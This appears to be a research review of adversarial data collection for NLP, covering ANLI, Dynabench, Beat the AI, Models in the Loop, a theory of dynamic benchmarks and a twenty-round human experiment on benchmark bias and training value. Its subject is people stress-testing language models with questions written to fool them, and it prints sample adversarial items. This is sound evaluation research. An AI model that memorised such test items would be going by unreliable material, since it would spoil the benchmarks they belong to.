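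A low score on ANLI may imply little about a model's performance on other examples. Kiela and colleagues noted that GPT-3, a large model from 2020, scored barely above chance on ANLI when it had only a few examples to learn from, and they took this as evidence that models were still far from human performance. GPT-3 was never one of the target models that ANLI's writers tried to fool, so the way the examples were chosen did not guarantee its low score. But only 9.52% of the examples written for ANLI were verified failures of the target models. A model that fails about two-thirds of these has failed about 6% of everything the writers produced, and the score does not measure its performance on the other 90%. GPT-3 may well have done badly on those too, but finding out would require a different test.

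### The case for testing the worst case

The best reply to these objections is that average performance may be the wrong thing to measure. Kiela and colleagues consider the average case "much less interesting" than the worst case, because people will use these systems in critical settings where a rare failure can matter greatly. On this view, the test can leave out skills the target model has mastered, because a tester looking for dangerous faults doesn't need many more examples of things that work.

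Kovatchev and colleagues also argue that it is fair to test models on unusual questions. They concede that their successful questions broke conversational norms by asking about minor details in awkward language. But people can understand surprising sentences, and a question that seems odd to someone who can see the passage may be natural for someone who can't. For example, a person might well ask a digital assistant where something was on a given date.

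This is a good argument for looking for failures, but not for using the fixed test set to compare models, because the set contains the *target's* worst cases. In the worked example, the second model is weakest at negation, which makes up only 27% of the test, so its 94% doesn't measure its own worst-case performance. To measure that, people would have to write questions against the second model as well.

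They would also need to report something other than the score, since every imperfect model scores zero on its own failures. The natural candidate is the verified error rate, which Kiela and colleagues propose as a metric. The better a model is, the less often people can make it fail. If writers sampled the task at random, this rate would be the denominator of the selection formula. It would be 6% for the first model and 9% for the second, ranking them correctly. It would also distinguish the pedant from a poor reader, because the pedant's failures would be much harder to find.

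With real writers, the rate depends on them as well as on the model. In the contest that the Austin team won, the three writers in Romero Diaz's team were credited with 47 successes in 100 questions, compared with 62 for the winners. Bartolo and colleagues' *Models in the Loop* reports larger differences. Its target stayed the same, but the verified error rate ranged from under 1% to above 9%, depending on how the workers wrote. Even when workers never saw the target's answers, suggesting questions to them, starting with those the target had done worst on, raised the rate from 0.63% to 4.02%. A rate therefore means very little without a description of the writers and their tools.

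Even comparisons between models can be hard to interpret. An earlier study reported a rate of 8.8% for a RoBERTa model. Bartolo and colleagues found a much lower rate, 1.86%, when workers wrote against the target without suggestions. They attributed the difference partly to a more robust model and partly to stricter checking of the examples, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the two rates alone.

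When conditions are similar, the rate at which writers fool a model seems to reflect the model's quality. In *Beat the AI*, where the instructions and the kind of passage stayed the same, writers succeeded less often against stronger models. Nie and colleagues say that a lower rate means a better model if the quality of the writers and the difficulty of the texts stay constant.

### Writing against several models

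Kiela and colleagues propose using several models as the target, and the selection formula also gives some indication of when this helps. Suppose a program picks one of the two models in the example at random for each item, much as ANLI did with its copies of RoBERTa, and keeps the item if the chosen model fails. The table gives the resulting scores for the original target (A), the second model (B), and a third model (C) that errs on 8% of negation items and 20% of numerical reasoning items. The figures assume that the models' errors are independent within each type.

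| Model | Accuracy on the whole task | Test collected against A | Test collected against B | Test collected against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% | 0% | 95.8% | 57.5% |
| B | 91.0% | 93.7% | 0% | 37.5% |
| C | 89.6% | 83.2% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The joint test correctly ranks A above B. With two targets and random sampling, it always ranks the better model first, whether or not the models' failures are independent. If A and B err on fractions $e_A$ and $e_B$ of the task, A's lead on the joint test is $(e_B - e_A)/(e_A + e_B)$, which is 20 percentage points here.

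But C, the worst of the three, scores far above both, because nobody collected its failures. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for future models, but they assume that a varied group of targets is a reasonable approximation if its members are fairly good at the task. In the example, C has a large advantage even though both targets get more than 90% of the task right. This advantage would shrink if C's errors overlapped more with those of A and B, so the approximation is better for new models that resemble the targets.

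### What Bowman accepts and what he would build

Bowman objects to adversarial collection only for building fixed benchmarks to evaluate or compare future models, a narrower position than the title of his talk suggests (abstract in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)*, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2022). He considers the method promising for gathering training data, finding out when models fail and comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

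For such comparisons, Bowman and Dahl suggest holding periodic adversarial competitions and using an ordinary benchmark for frequent testing. Writers would attack each of several systems, and the result would be how difficult it was to find valid failures in each. This is close to using the verified error rate as a metric, except that all the systems are attacked in the same event. Bowman and Dahl disagree with Dynabench's founders about such competitions less than the wording on either side implies. Their dispute is mainly over saving the failures and later using them to score a model that was not attacked.

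Bowman recommends collecting data for the benchmark itself "the hard, slow, boring way", by deciding which phenomena and kinds of text matter, hiring careful workers to write a representative sample, and checking it thoroughly. Adversarial collection can still help in choosing the phenomena. He also suggests using unqualified people as the adversary instead of a model, so that no model scores zero by design. He admits that this is slower but thinks it is manageable, because models that have already learned from huge amounts of text no longer need a large training set with each benchmark. Small test sets have also become safer to use, because adjusting a model's training settings matters much less than it did.

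The number of items a test needs depends on how difficult they are. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of errors, takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. This expense is a practical reason to select difficult items. Bowman and Dahl want benchmarks to be harder, larger or both, and object only to letting a model's errors define what counts as hard.

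To build a representative sample, someone also has to know what it should represent. Adversarial selection can distort the shares $p_t$ only if those shares exist, and Bowman and Dahl acknowledge that NLI and reading comprehension often have no natural source of examples that isolates the skills in question. People don't normally label pairs of sentences as entailments or contradictions, so someone has to decide how much negation a representative NLI test should contain. Bowman and Dahl are wary of leaving this decision to experts, who might favour the phenomena they already study. They suggest that experts instead fill gaps and correct artifacts in examples written by non-expert workers.

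## Training on one batch of adversarial data: controlled comparisons

Bowman's objections to adversarial test sets leave open whether the same data is good for training. To find out, researchers can train one copy of a model on adversarial data and another on an equal amount of standard data. They then compare the two on out-of-domain tests, whose texts come from different sources than the training data or whose writers worked in a different way.

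This experiment is easy to get wrong because adversarial and standard datasets usually differ in more than whether the writers worked against a model. Often different workers wrote them, in different years, from different texts and for different pay, and any of these differences could affect what a model learns.

### Writers assigned at random

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a newer model of the same general type, and the third wrote questions without a model to fool. All three groups worked from the same passages, and the researchers compared training sets of equal size.

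They then trained several models, including RoBERTa, on each set. On three adversarial test sets from earlier work, RoBERTa matched the reference answer exactly more often after training on adversarial questions than after training on standard ones, by 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 percentage points. Nobody in the study had tried to fool RoBERTa, so the gains can't come merely from correcting a model's own recorded mistakes.

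On twelve out-of-domain datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than models trained on standard questions. On ordinary questions from the no-model group, RoBERTa scored 67.9 after training on questions that had fooled a target model and 74.4 after training on standard questions.

A model tends to do best on questions collected in the same way as its training data. This favours adversarial training on the adversarial tests and standard training on the no-model group's questions. The 6.5-point gap on the no-model group's questions shows that the two kinds of question differ, but not which is better for general use. The twelve out-of-domain datasets are a fairer comparison, and there the standard data usually won. Even these may favour standard data somewhat, because people wrote most reading-comprehension datasets without testing their questions against a model.

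The experiment covers a single batch of adversarial data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), which collected data over twenty rounds, starts from the hypothesis that many rounds would overcome this limitation.

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

A set of questions that fooled a model differs from a standard set for two reasons. The writers were trying to fool the model, which may lead them to paraphrase more or ask about less obvious details. The set also excludes every question that the model answered correctly.

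To separate these effects, Kaushik and colleagues built two kinds of training set from the adversarial writers' questions. The "fooled" sets contain only questions the target model got wrong, while the "random" sets were sampled from all the questions. Comparing the random sets with standard questions measures the effect of trying to fool the model, and comparing them with the fooled sets measures the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

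This selection could do harm for two reasons. In the previous section's example, negation makes up 80% of the task but only 27% of the target's failures, so training data made up of failures alone would contain far too little ordinary negation. Questions the target fails are also more likely to have wrong or debatable labels. In ANLI's later rounds, other people confirmed only about half of the target's apparent errors. On the other hand, training a similar model on questions the target already answers correctly may improve it little.

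ANLI provides some evidence for the last point. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of verified failures and unverified examples, which are essentially those the target got right. Training on the verified failures gave much higher accuracy, and with unverified examples from the later rounds, accuracy dropped to chance. But the researchers measured this on ANLI's development sets, which consist entirely of verified failures. A model trained only on the target's successes is poorly prepared for such a test but may still do well on others.

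### A small randomised study with the opposite result

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues also assigned workers at random and gave them passages from a common pool. They collected 2,000 questions with a target model and 2,000 without one, then trained an ELECTRA model on each set. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

| Test | After standard data | After adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
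| SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Questions written against BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Questions written against BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Questions written against RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Average of twelve varied datasets | 52.0 | 58.8 |

The adversarial data again helped on adversarial tests and slightly lowered scores on SQuAD. But it also did better on all twelve of the varied datasets, which came from a 2019 competition called MRQA. Its lead was 20.1 points on SearchQA, which pairs trivia clues with search results, and 15.3 on DROP, where many questions require comparing or counting, but only 0.1 on the competition's version of SQuAD. SearchQA and DROP account for over 40% of the average gain, and without them the average lead would be 4.7 points instead of 6.8. DROP also may not count as an ordinary test, since its writers worked against a BiDAF model.

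At this study's verified error rate, about 37 of the 2,000 adversarial questions were confirmed failures. The set is therefore much closer to Kaushik and colleagues' random sets than to their fooled sets, and nearly all of the benefit must come from how people write when trying to beat a model.

The study's other conditions also give little support to Bartolo and colleagues' working assumption that a higher error rate means better training data. Writers worked against the target model in sixteen conditions, and in fifteen of these a second model also suggested questions. The condition without suggestions had the lowest verified error rate of the sixteen and the highest average on the twelve datasets. Two conditions with verified error rates of about 9.5% averaged only 55.2 and 55.5. The suggestions changed the questions in other ways too, so these results don't prove that successfully fooling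 the model is useless for training.

They caution that their training sets were small and that adversarial data tends to help more when data is scarce, probably because the examples are more varied. A model with only 2,000 examples may gain from almost any increase in variety. This could partly explain why their result differs from Kaushik and colleagues' larger study.

### How the strength of the target changes the result

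For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues collected three adversarial datasets in which every question had to beat the target model. They trained on each dataset separately and compared the results with those from training on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. This controls for the amount of data and the choice of passages, but not for the writers, since other workers had written the SQuAD questions years earlier.

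They tested on their own collections and on SQuAD, DROP and Natural Questions, which contains queries people had typed into Google. From DROP and Natural Questions, they kept only questions whose answer is a span of the passage. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
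| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written against one target model also improves scores on questions written against another. Training RoBERTa on questions written against BiDAF, by far the weakest target, raised its score on questions written against RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9. Training it on questions written against RoBERTa itself raised the score only slightly more, to 41.0. So adversarial training data can remain useful after its target becomes obsolete, which happens quickly.

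These gains are also too large to come from retraining alone. Copies of RoBERTa retrained on SQuAD averaged only 26.7 on the questions written against the original model.

On SQuAD, performance fell steadily as questions were written against stronger models, from 82.8 with standard training data to 72.1 with questions written against RoBERTa. On Natural Questions, training on questions written against BiDAF gave better results than training on SQuAD, but the advantage shrank with questions written against BERT and disappeared with those written against RoBERTa. The pattern was clearer with a BERT model trained on the same sets, which scored 68.2 on Natural Questions after training on SQuAD, 69.8 with the BiDAF questions, 65.7 with the BERT questions, and 62.4 with the RoBERTa questions.

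Bartolo and colleagues conclude in *Beat the AI* that training on adversarial questions generalises well to ordinary ones, though this gradually declines as the target models improve. The evidence for good generalisation comes mainly from the questions collected against BiDAF. Kaushik and colleagues used BERT and ELECTRA as targets, and when Bartolo and colleagues used BERT or RoBERTa, they also found losses on SQuAD and mixed results on Natural Questions. The two studies therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest.

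Part of the loss probably comes from a change in the kind of question. The researchers labelled 100 questions from each dataset by what a reader must do to answer them. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the questions from SQuAD, 42% from Natural Questions, and only 8% from the BiDAF collection. Such a collection gives a model little training in finding a plainly stated answer, as many ordinary questions require.

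The quality of the training data may also have declined. Other people failed to answer more of the development and test questions when the target model was stronger, but the researchers did not check every training question this way. If the training sets followed the same pattern, they contained more faulty or confusing questions when the target was stronger. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the decline comes from this and how much from the change in question types.

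The effect also depends on the model being trained. Training BiDAF itself on any of the adversarial collections lowered its SQuAD score from 54.3 to about 20 and did not improve its performance on the questions written against it. Apparently it could not learn from such questions without the broad language training that BERT and RoBERTa had received.

### Replacing standard data or adding to it

In the experiments so far, adversarial questions replaced all the standard ones. Developers who already have a large standard dataset are more likely to add adversarial questions to it, and the results then look much better.

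When Bartolo and colleagues combined each adversarial collection with SQuAD's full training set of about 88,000 questions, the drop in SQuAD scores disappeared. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD alone and between 86.5 and 86.7 when any of the three collections was added. Adding the collection written against RoBERTa raised its score on questions of that kind from 26.7 to 45.9, compared with 41.0 after training on that collection alone. Adversarial questions made up only about a tenth of each mixture. The researchers did not report scores on Natural Questions or DROP for these mixtures, so the experiment shows that mixing protects performance on the original dataset but does not show whether it helps on unfamiliar ones.

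*Models in the Loop* includes that comparison on a smaller scale. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to both training sets turned the adversarial set's small deficit on SQuAD into a small lead, 89.3 to 88.9. Its lead on the twelve varied datasets shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0 because the standard set gained more from the added questions. This would make sense if part of the adversarial set's advantage came from having so little training data.

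ANLI's equal-size comparison is also a mixing experiment. Nie and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI and MultiNLI, about 943,000 examples. They trained another on the same number of examples, but replaced some of the SNLI and MultiNLI data with ANLI's 163,000 examples. MultiNLI has one score for the kinds of text in its training set and another for other kinds.

| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
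|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% / 90.6% |
| Same total, about a sixth of it from ANLI | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% / 90.7% |

The researchers repeated this comparison with fewer total examples and got nearly the same result. They conclude that a model learns more from each adversarial example than from each standard one. The results on ANLI's own tests clearly support this, but SNLI and MultiNLI scores changed by at most a tenth of a point in the full-size comparison, which shows only that the replacement did no harm. These scores depend only weakly on the amount of training data, since models trained on the smaller set of standard examples scored within about a point of those trained on the full set.

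Most of the improvement on ANLI's second and third rounds could come from learning how ANLI's writers phrase their hypotheses, without better inference from the premise. After training on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and the converted fact-checking data, RoBERTa got 48.9% right on the second-round test and 44.4% on the third. A version trained on the same data with the premises removed got 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues take the small difference as a sign of how hard the tests are. The first-round gain is more convincing, because the full model scored 73.8% and the version without premises 49.7%.

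When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, its score on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 83.5%, and its scores on MultiNLI fell from nearly 91% to just over 86%. As in *Beat the AI*, scores fell when adversarial data replaced all other training data. But the training sets weren't the same size, since ANLI has only about a sixth as many examples as SNLI and MultiNLI combined. The researchers point out that 86% on MultiNLI matches BERT's score after training on all 943,000 SNLI and MultiNLI examples. The larger fall on SNLI may also reflect its short photograph captions, which differ greatly from ANLI's multi-sentence passages.

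*Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) varied the share of difficult examples in the training data. These were pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, such as a film review and an edited copy that reverses its verdict. The researchers kept the training set at 2,000 reviews and changed how many of the positive ones had an edited negative partner. Nobody wrote these pairs against a model, so the results apply to adversarial collection only by analogy.

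| Share with an edited partner | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 73.0% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 70.4% |

BERT's accuracy on edited reviews kept rising as the share of edited reviews in its training data grew. On the other three tests, its accuracy was highest when edited reviews made up 10% of the training data, and at 90% it was lower than with none. The improvements at 10% on Amazon and Yelp were within the run-to-run variation, and RoBERTa's results were too erratic to show a clear best share. But Elangovan and colleagues' results for BERT match the broader pattern that a small share of difficult examples does little harm and may help, while a training set made mostly of them improves performance on similar examples but worsens it on others.

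Mixing can also work with machine-generated questions. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a model that generates questions in the adversarial style. Adding these questions to the training data improved results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, by as much as 8.8 F1 on SearchQA, with little loss on the other three. Adversarial questions also helped most on SearchQA in *Models in the Loop*, so a favourable average over these datasets may depend heavily on including SearchQA.

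Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore explained by which datasets the studies tested on and whether they mixed adversarial data with standard data. ANLI's favourable comparison keeps five-sixths of the standard data and tests on the datasets that data came from. Kaushik and colleagues' unfavourable comparison replaces the standard questions and tests on unfamiliar datasets. Neither factor explains why *Models in the Loop* found gains where Kaushik and colleagues found losses, since both studies replaced the data and tested on a dozen varied datasets. The most likely causes are the size of the training sets and the share of questions that had fooled the target model, but the studies also used different target models, so we can't tell from these results which difference is responsible.

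### Ordinary questions and single skills

None of these scores directly measures whether adversarial training fixes failures on simple examples. SQuAD questions are ordinary, and many are easy, but they test a mix of skills and contain artifacts that a model can exploit. RoBERTa's drop from 82.8 to 72.1 on SQuAD could mean that it became worse at reading plain statements, or that it stopped using a shortcut that worked there.

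The model may also have learned to mark longer answers. Answers averaged 2.6 words in SQuAD and 3.2 in the collection written against RoBERTa. The model could then lose points for including an extra word or two, even when it has found the right place in the passage.

Gains are just as hard to interpret. A model that improves by an average of 6.8 points over twelve datasets may still be unable to work out who is a writer from "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." If those datasets contain few such items, failing all of them would barely affect the average. Measuring this skill requires tests that isolate it, such as HANS, CheckList or the stress tests, some of which Nie and colleagues also ran.

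The results may also not apply to current large models. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have at most a few hundred million adjustable parameters, and all of them learned the task by fine-tuning on the datasets under comparison. What such a model learns about questions depends heavily on a few thousand examples. Current large models are trained on an enormous variety of questions before any such fine-tuning, so a batch of adversarial examples might reduce their accuracy on ordinary questions less, and might also teach them less.

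## Many rounds: a mathematical model and a twenty-round experiment

A single batch of adversarial data is mostly a record of what writers tried against one model. The hope is that further rounds will fill its gaps. Once the target has learned from its failures on negation, for example, writers can no longer fool it that way and have to try something else. If the training set keeps the data from every round, it should eventually cover all the kinds of reasoning the task requires. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) states this hope boldly, saying that the cycle "can be repeated endlessly to create stronger models and harder benchmarks."

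As the model improves, writers might instead produce only a narrow set of strange sentences, and the model might lose earlier skills while learning new ones. A mathematical analysis and a twenty-round experiment, published about a year apart, examined whether the hope is justified.

### An idealised version of the rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models are bound to keep improving as rounds continue. They replaced the people and networks with simple operations:

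- The task is a probability distribution $D$ over items, each with a correct answer. Standard data, $D_0$, contains items from the same task, possibly in different proportions.
- The learner takes any mixture of data and returns a model that errs on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of that mixture.
- The writers take a model and return all its failures, in the proportions in which they occur in $D$.
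- The next training mixture combines the standard data with the failures of every earlier model, usually in equal parts.
- At the end, all the models vote on each item, and the majority answer counts.

The analysis also assumes unlimited data and, at first, that a perfect model exists. Real writers find only some of a model's failures, so these assumptions favour the method. Shirali and colleagues point out that this makes their negative results stronger.

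The aim is to get the error well below $\epsilon$. A model that is 95% accurate can still be useless to people whose questions are mostly among the 5% it gets wrong.

The vote is a departure from practice, since ANLI's researchers used only the models from the latest round.

### Why the first three rounds help

If the learner were perfect ($\epsilon = 0$), each new model would correctly answer every question its predecessors got wrong. No two models would share an error, so a majority vote of three models would always be right.

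An imperfect learner also benefits. The argument is easiest to follow when the standard data has the same proportions as the task:

1. The first model errs on at most $\epsilon$ of the task.
2. The second trains on a mixture that is half standard data and half the first model's failures. It errs on at most $\epsilon$ of the whole mixture, and so on at most $2\epsilon$ of either half. The two models therefore share errors on at most $2\epsilon \times \epsilon = 2\epsilon^2$ of the task.
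3. The third trains on three equal parts and errs on at most $3\epsilon$ of any one of them. It shares at most $3\epsilon^2$ with the first model and $3\epsilon \times 2\epsilon = 6\epsilon^2$ with the second.

The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three models are wrong, and this happens on at most $11\epsilon^2$ of the task. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, this bound is 0.11%, about a ninth of the error allowed for the first model. But if $\epsilon$ is above about 9%, $11\epsilon^2$ is larger than $\epsilon$, so the proof doesn't guarantee any improvement. The guarantee also weakens when the standard data differs from the task.

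### How progress can stop

Shirali and colleagues then prove that further rounds may bring little further improvement. For any number of rounds, and any weighting of the data and the votes, they construct a task and a series of models that satisfy all the rules but whose combined vote is still wrong on at least $\epsilon^2/8$ of the task.

For $\epsilon$ = 10%, their construction gives a task with 800 equally common types of item. Each model fails on type 1 and on 19 new types, 20 in all.

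| Round | Types the newest model fails on | Its error on the task | Its error on its training mixture | Types the vote gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1–20 |
| 2 | 1 and 21–39 | 2.5% | 3.75% | 1, with ties on 38 others |
| 3 | 1 and 40–58 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 1 |
| 20 | 1 and 363–381 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 1 |

From the third round on, the vote is wrong only on type 1, which makes up 0.125% of the task, and it never improves. After the twentieth round, the construction reuses earlier models in an order that keeps each one's training error within the permitted 10%.

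The writers find type 1 in every round, and it enters the training data every time, so incomplete coverage does not cause this stall. Type 1 makes up only a twentieth of each set of failures, so a learner allowed 10% errors can keep getting it wrong. The newest model alone does worse than the vote because it corrects 19 old errors each round and makes 19 new ones.

A real learner might do better. By the twentieth round, type 1 makes up nearly 5% of the training mixture, about 38 times its share of the task. Most networks would probably learn a type that common unless they lacked the ability, but the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee it.

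The widely repeated conclusion that progress stalls after three rounds is also slightly too strong. Three rounds guarantee an error of at most $11\epsilon^2$, and the floor in the bad case is $\epsilon^2/8$, which is 88 times smaller, so later rounds could still make a useful difference. The proof rules out only a general guarantee that they will bring the error below the order of $\epsilon^2$.

### Random labels attract the process

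The results are worse when some labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of items are labeled by coin toss and the learner otherwise errs on at most 1% of all items. Among 1,000 items, 50 have random labels, and any model's predictions will differ from about 25 of those labels. The model makes at most 10 genuine errors, so random labels account for about 25 of at most 35 apparent failures, or at least 71%. When the writers add these failures to an equal amount of standard data, random labels affect at least 38% of the next training mixture instead of 5%.

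Shirali and colleagues prove that such items can remain a large share of the data for many rounds. Their model has no verifiers, who in practice would catch many of these items, as they did in ANLI. The problem may grow as target models improve. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) report in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* that people trying to stump large language models sometimes resort to questions that are ambiguous, subjective or confusing to other people too.

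### A nested design

To get below $\epsilon^2$, Shirali and colleagues arrange nine rounds in three groups of three. The models in the first group vote, and writers collect examples that this vote gets wrong. The second group starts from these examples and the standard data. The third starts from the standard data and the examples that either earlier vote got wrong. A final vote combines the three group votes.

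This brings the error down to the order of $\epsilon^3$, and an example with error of that order shows that the design cannot guarantee anything better. However, the groups have to run one after another, since separate teams of writers might find the same weaknesses, and the finished system consists of nine models instead of one. Adding another layer would take 27 rounds, more than any experiment had attempted.

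The advantage is proven only for extremely accurate learners. The proven bound is $543\epsilon^3$ when standard data matches the task. That is lower than the three-round bound only if $\epsilon$ is below about 2%, and lower than the $\epsilon^2/8$ floor only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.02%. The nested design may do better than its bound in practice, but the proof does not show it would help the models in this report, which have far higher error rates.

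Shirali and colleagues also consider using each round's failures to modify the model directly, much as boosting combines many weak classifiers into one strong one. In theory this reduces the error to zero, but it is either very slow or requires calculations over every possible item.

### Simulated rounds

To check whether the bad case was too contrived to ever occur, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and on 50,000 pairs from SNLI. They first trained a small network and kept only the items it got right, which ensured that a perfect solution existed. Then they repeatedly trained new networks of the same kind, giving more weight to items that earlier networks got wrong. They ran this 100 times on the photographs and 50 times on SNLI.

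The vote never reached zero error on average, even after 20 or more rounds. Runs that resembled the constructed case early on, in that their models kept sharing the same errors, tended to end with higher error. The correlation between this resemblance and the final error was 0.46 for the photographs and 0.68 for SNLI. The vote's error at the same early stage had almost no power to predict the final error.

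These results make it more plausible that the stall is real. But no human writers took part, and the networks were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable parameters. The SNLI network used pre-trained representations of single words but was not a pre-trained language model like RoBERTa. The base network for SNLI got only 68% of its own training examples right. A large pre-trained model might retain much more from earlier rounds.

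### Twenty rounds with human writers

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* describes the most direct test of the coverage hope. Eric Wallace, who had also led the trivia project, and three colleagues wanted to know what years of adversarial collection would produce. They could not do this for all of NLI, so they limited the task to ten paragraphs and ran many rounds quickly.

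The paragraphs came from old books on Project Gutenberg, with subjects including Michael Faraday's childhood, yellow fever, the trial of Socrates and a badly made squirrel cage. Writers composed hypotheses that were either definitely true given the paragraph or not. The researchers ran three versions, or arms, side by side:

- In the first arm, writers saw no model.
- In the second, they wrote against a RoBERTa model that never changed.
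- In the third, they wrote against a model that started out the same but learned from all the arm's data after every round.

Each arm collected 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds, or 11,000 in total. More than 100 people wrote for each arm, and nobody could write for more than one. In the arms with a model, writers received feedback and bonuses much as in ANLI, and the training data again included hypotheses that the model had answered correctly. At least three other people labelled each hypothesis. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed.

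Two hypotheses about Michael Faraday show the difference in style. A writer working without a model wrote that his mother was named Margaret, which is almost explicit in the paragraph. Another writer, working against the updated model, wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." The model misclassified this hypothesis, which is true because the paragraph describes his father as the third of ten children.

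For the test, three of the researchers wrote 680 hypotheses about the same paragraphs, and five other specialists wrote 320. None of them worked against a model. Fifteen online workers labelled each item, and the researchers dropped 21 items on which fewer than ten workers gave the expected answer. Other workers averaged 93.2% on the rest. One published example still looks wrong. It credits a yellow fever experiment to "Dr. Daniel Cruz" and counts as true, but the paragraph names Dr. Daniel Ruiz, who was working in Vera Cruz.

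### Standard data led, then fell behind

For each round, the researchers trained a new RoBERTa model on all the data each arm had collected so far, using five random starting points. For the first four rounds, standard data gave the highest accuracy on the expert test. The standard arm's accuracy then levelled off, while the adversarial arms kept improving. After 20 rounds, the updated-model arm had the highest accuracy, 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the standard arm, which implies a standard score of about 79%.

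This reversal may help explain why a single batch of adversarial data lowered scores on unfamiliar questions in Kaushik and colleagues' randomised study. But the two experiments also differ in task and tests, so the number of rounds is only one possible reason.

The researchers compared the final models with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The updated-model arm beat both the standard arm ($p < 0.01$) and the fixed-model arm ($p < 0.05$), and the fixed-model arm beat the standard arm ($p < 0.05$). Such differences would be unlikely if the models were equally good on items of this kind. But each arm ran only once, and the test does not measure how much the result would change with other writers.

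The updated-model arm led even though it had less data. Verifiers rejected more of the adversarial hypotheses, leaving 6,911 in that arm and 7,684 in the standard arm. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, but the researchers still considered it better value because standard data had stopped helping.

The advantage also doesn't depend entirely on the model that the writers attacked. ALBERT, a different pre-trained model, scored 69.1% before training on any of the three datasets. It reached 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the updated-model data than with standard data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa.

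### What changed in the writing

The verified error rate stayed roughly constant against the fixed model and fell against the updated one. As the updated model became harder to fool, writers used increasingly complex sentences. Sentence complexity hardly changed in the other two arms.

The researchers compared equal-sized samples from the three arms. The last row of the table gives the overall share of true hypotheses in each arm, for comparison with the row above.

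| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Syntactic complexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
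| Share true when over 90% of the words come from the paragraph | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Share true among all hypotheses | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The evidence for greater variety is modest, because hypotheses in the updated-model arm were 20% longer than standard ones, and longer sentences tend to contain a greater number of different words and word pairs. Hypotheses written against the fixed model resembled each other slightly more than standard ones did, as measured by the similarity scores. This may be because writers could keep using a trick that worked, which they couldn't do if the model were updated to resist it.

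The results for artifacts are mixed. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell by about six points in both adversarial arms, so updating the model made no clear difference. Part of the fall reflects a more even balance of labels. Always answering "not definitely true" would get 58.5% right in the standard arm and 54.6% in the updated-model arm. The hypothesis-only model beat this baseline by about 17 points in the standard arm and 15 in the updated-model arm.

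The word-overlap clue, however, almost disappeared in the updated-model arm. There, hypotheses made up almost entirely of words from the paragraph were true 1.9 points more often than hypotheses in general, compared with 12.7 points in the standard arm.

### Do the proof and the experiment conflict?

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* summarises the theory as a proof that progress "can stall after a few iterations". The theorem describes a worst case, so it does not predict that a given project will stop improving after three rounds, and twenty rounds of improvement in one experiment do not contradict it.

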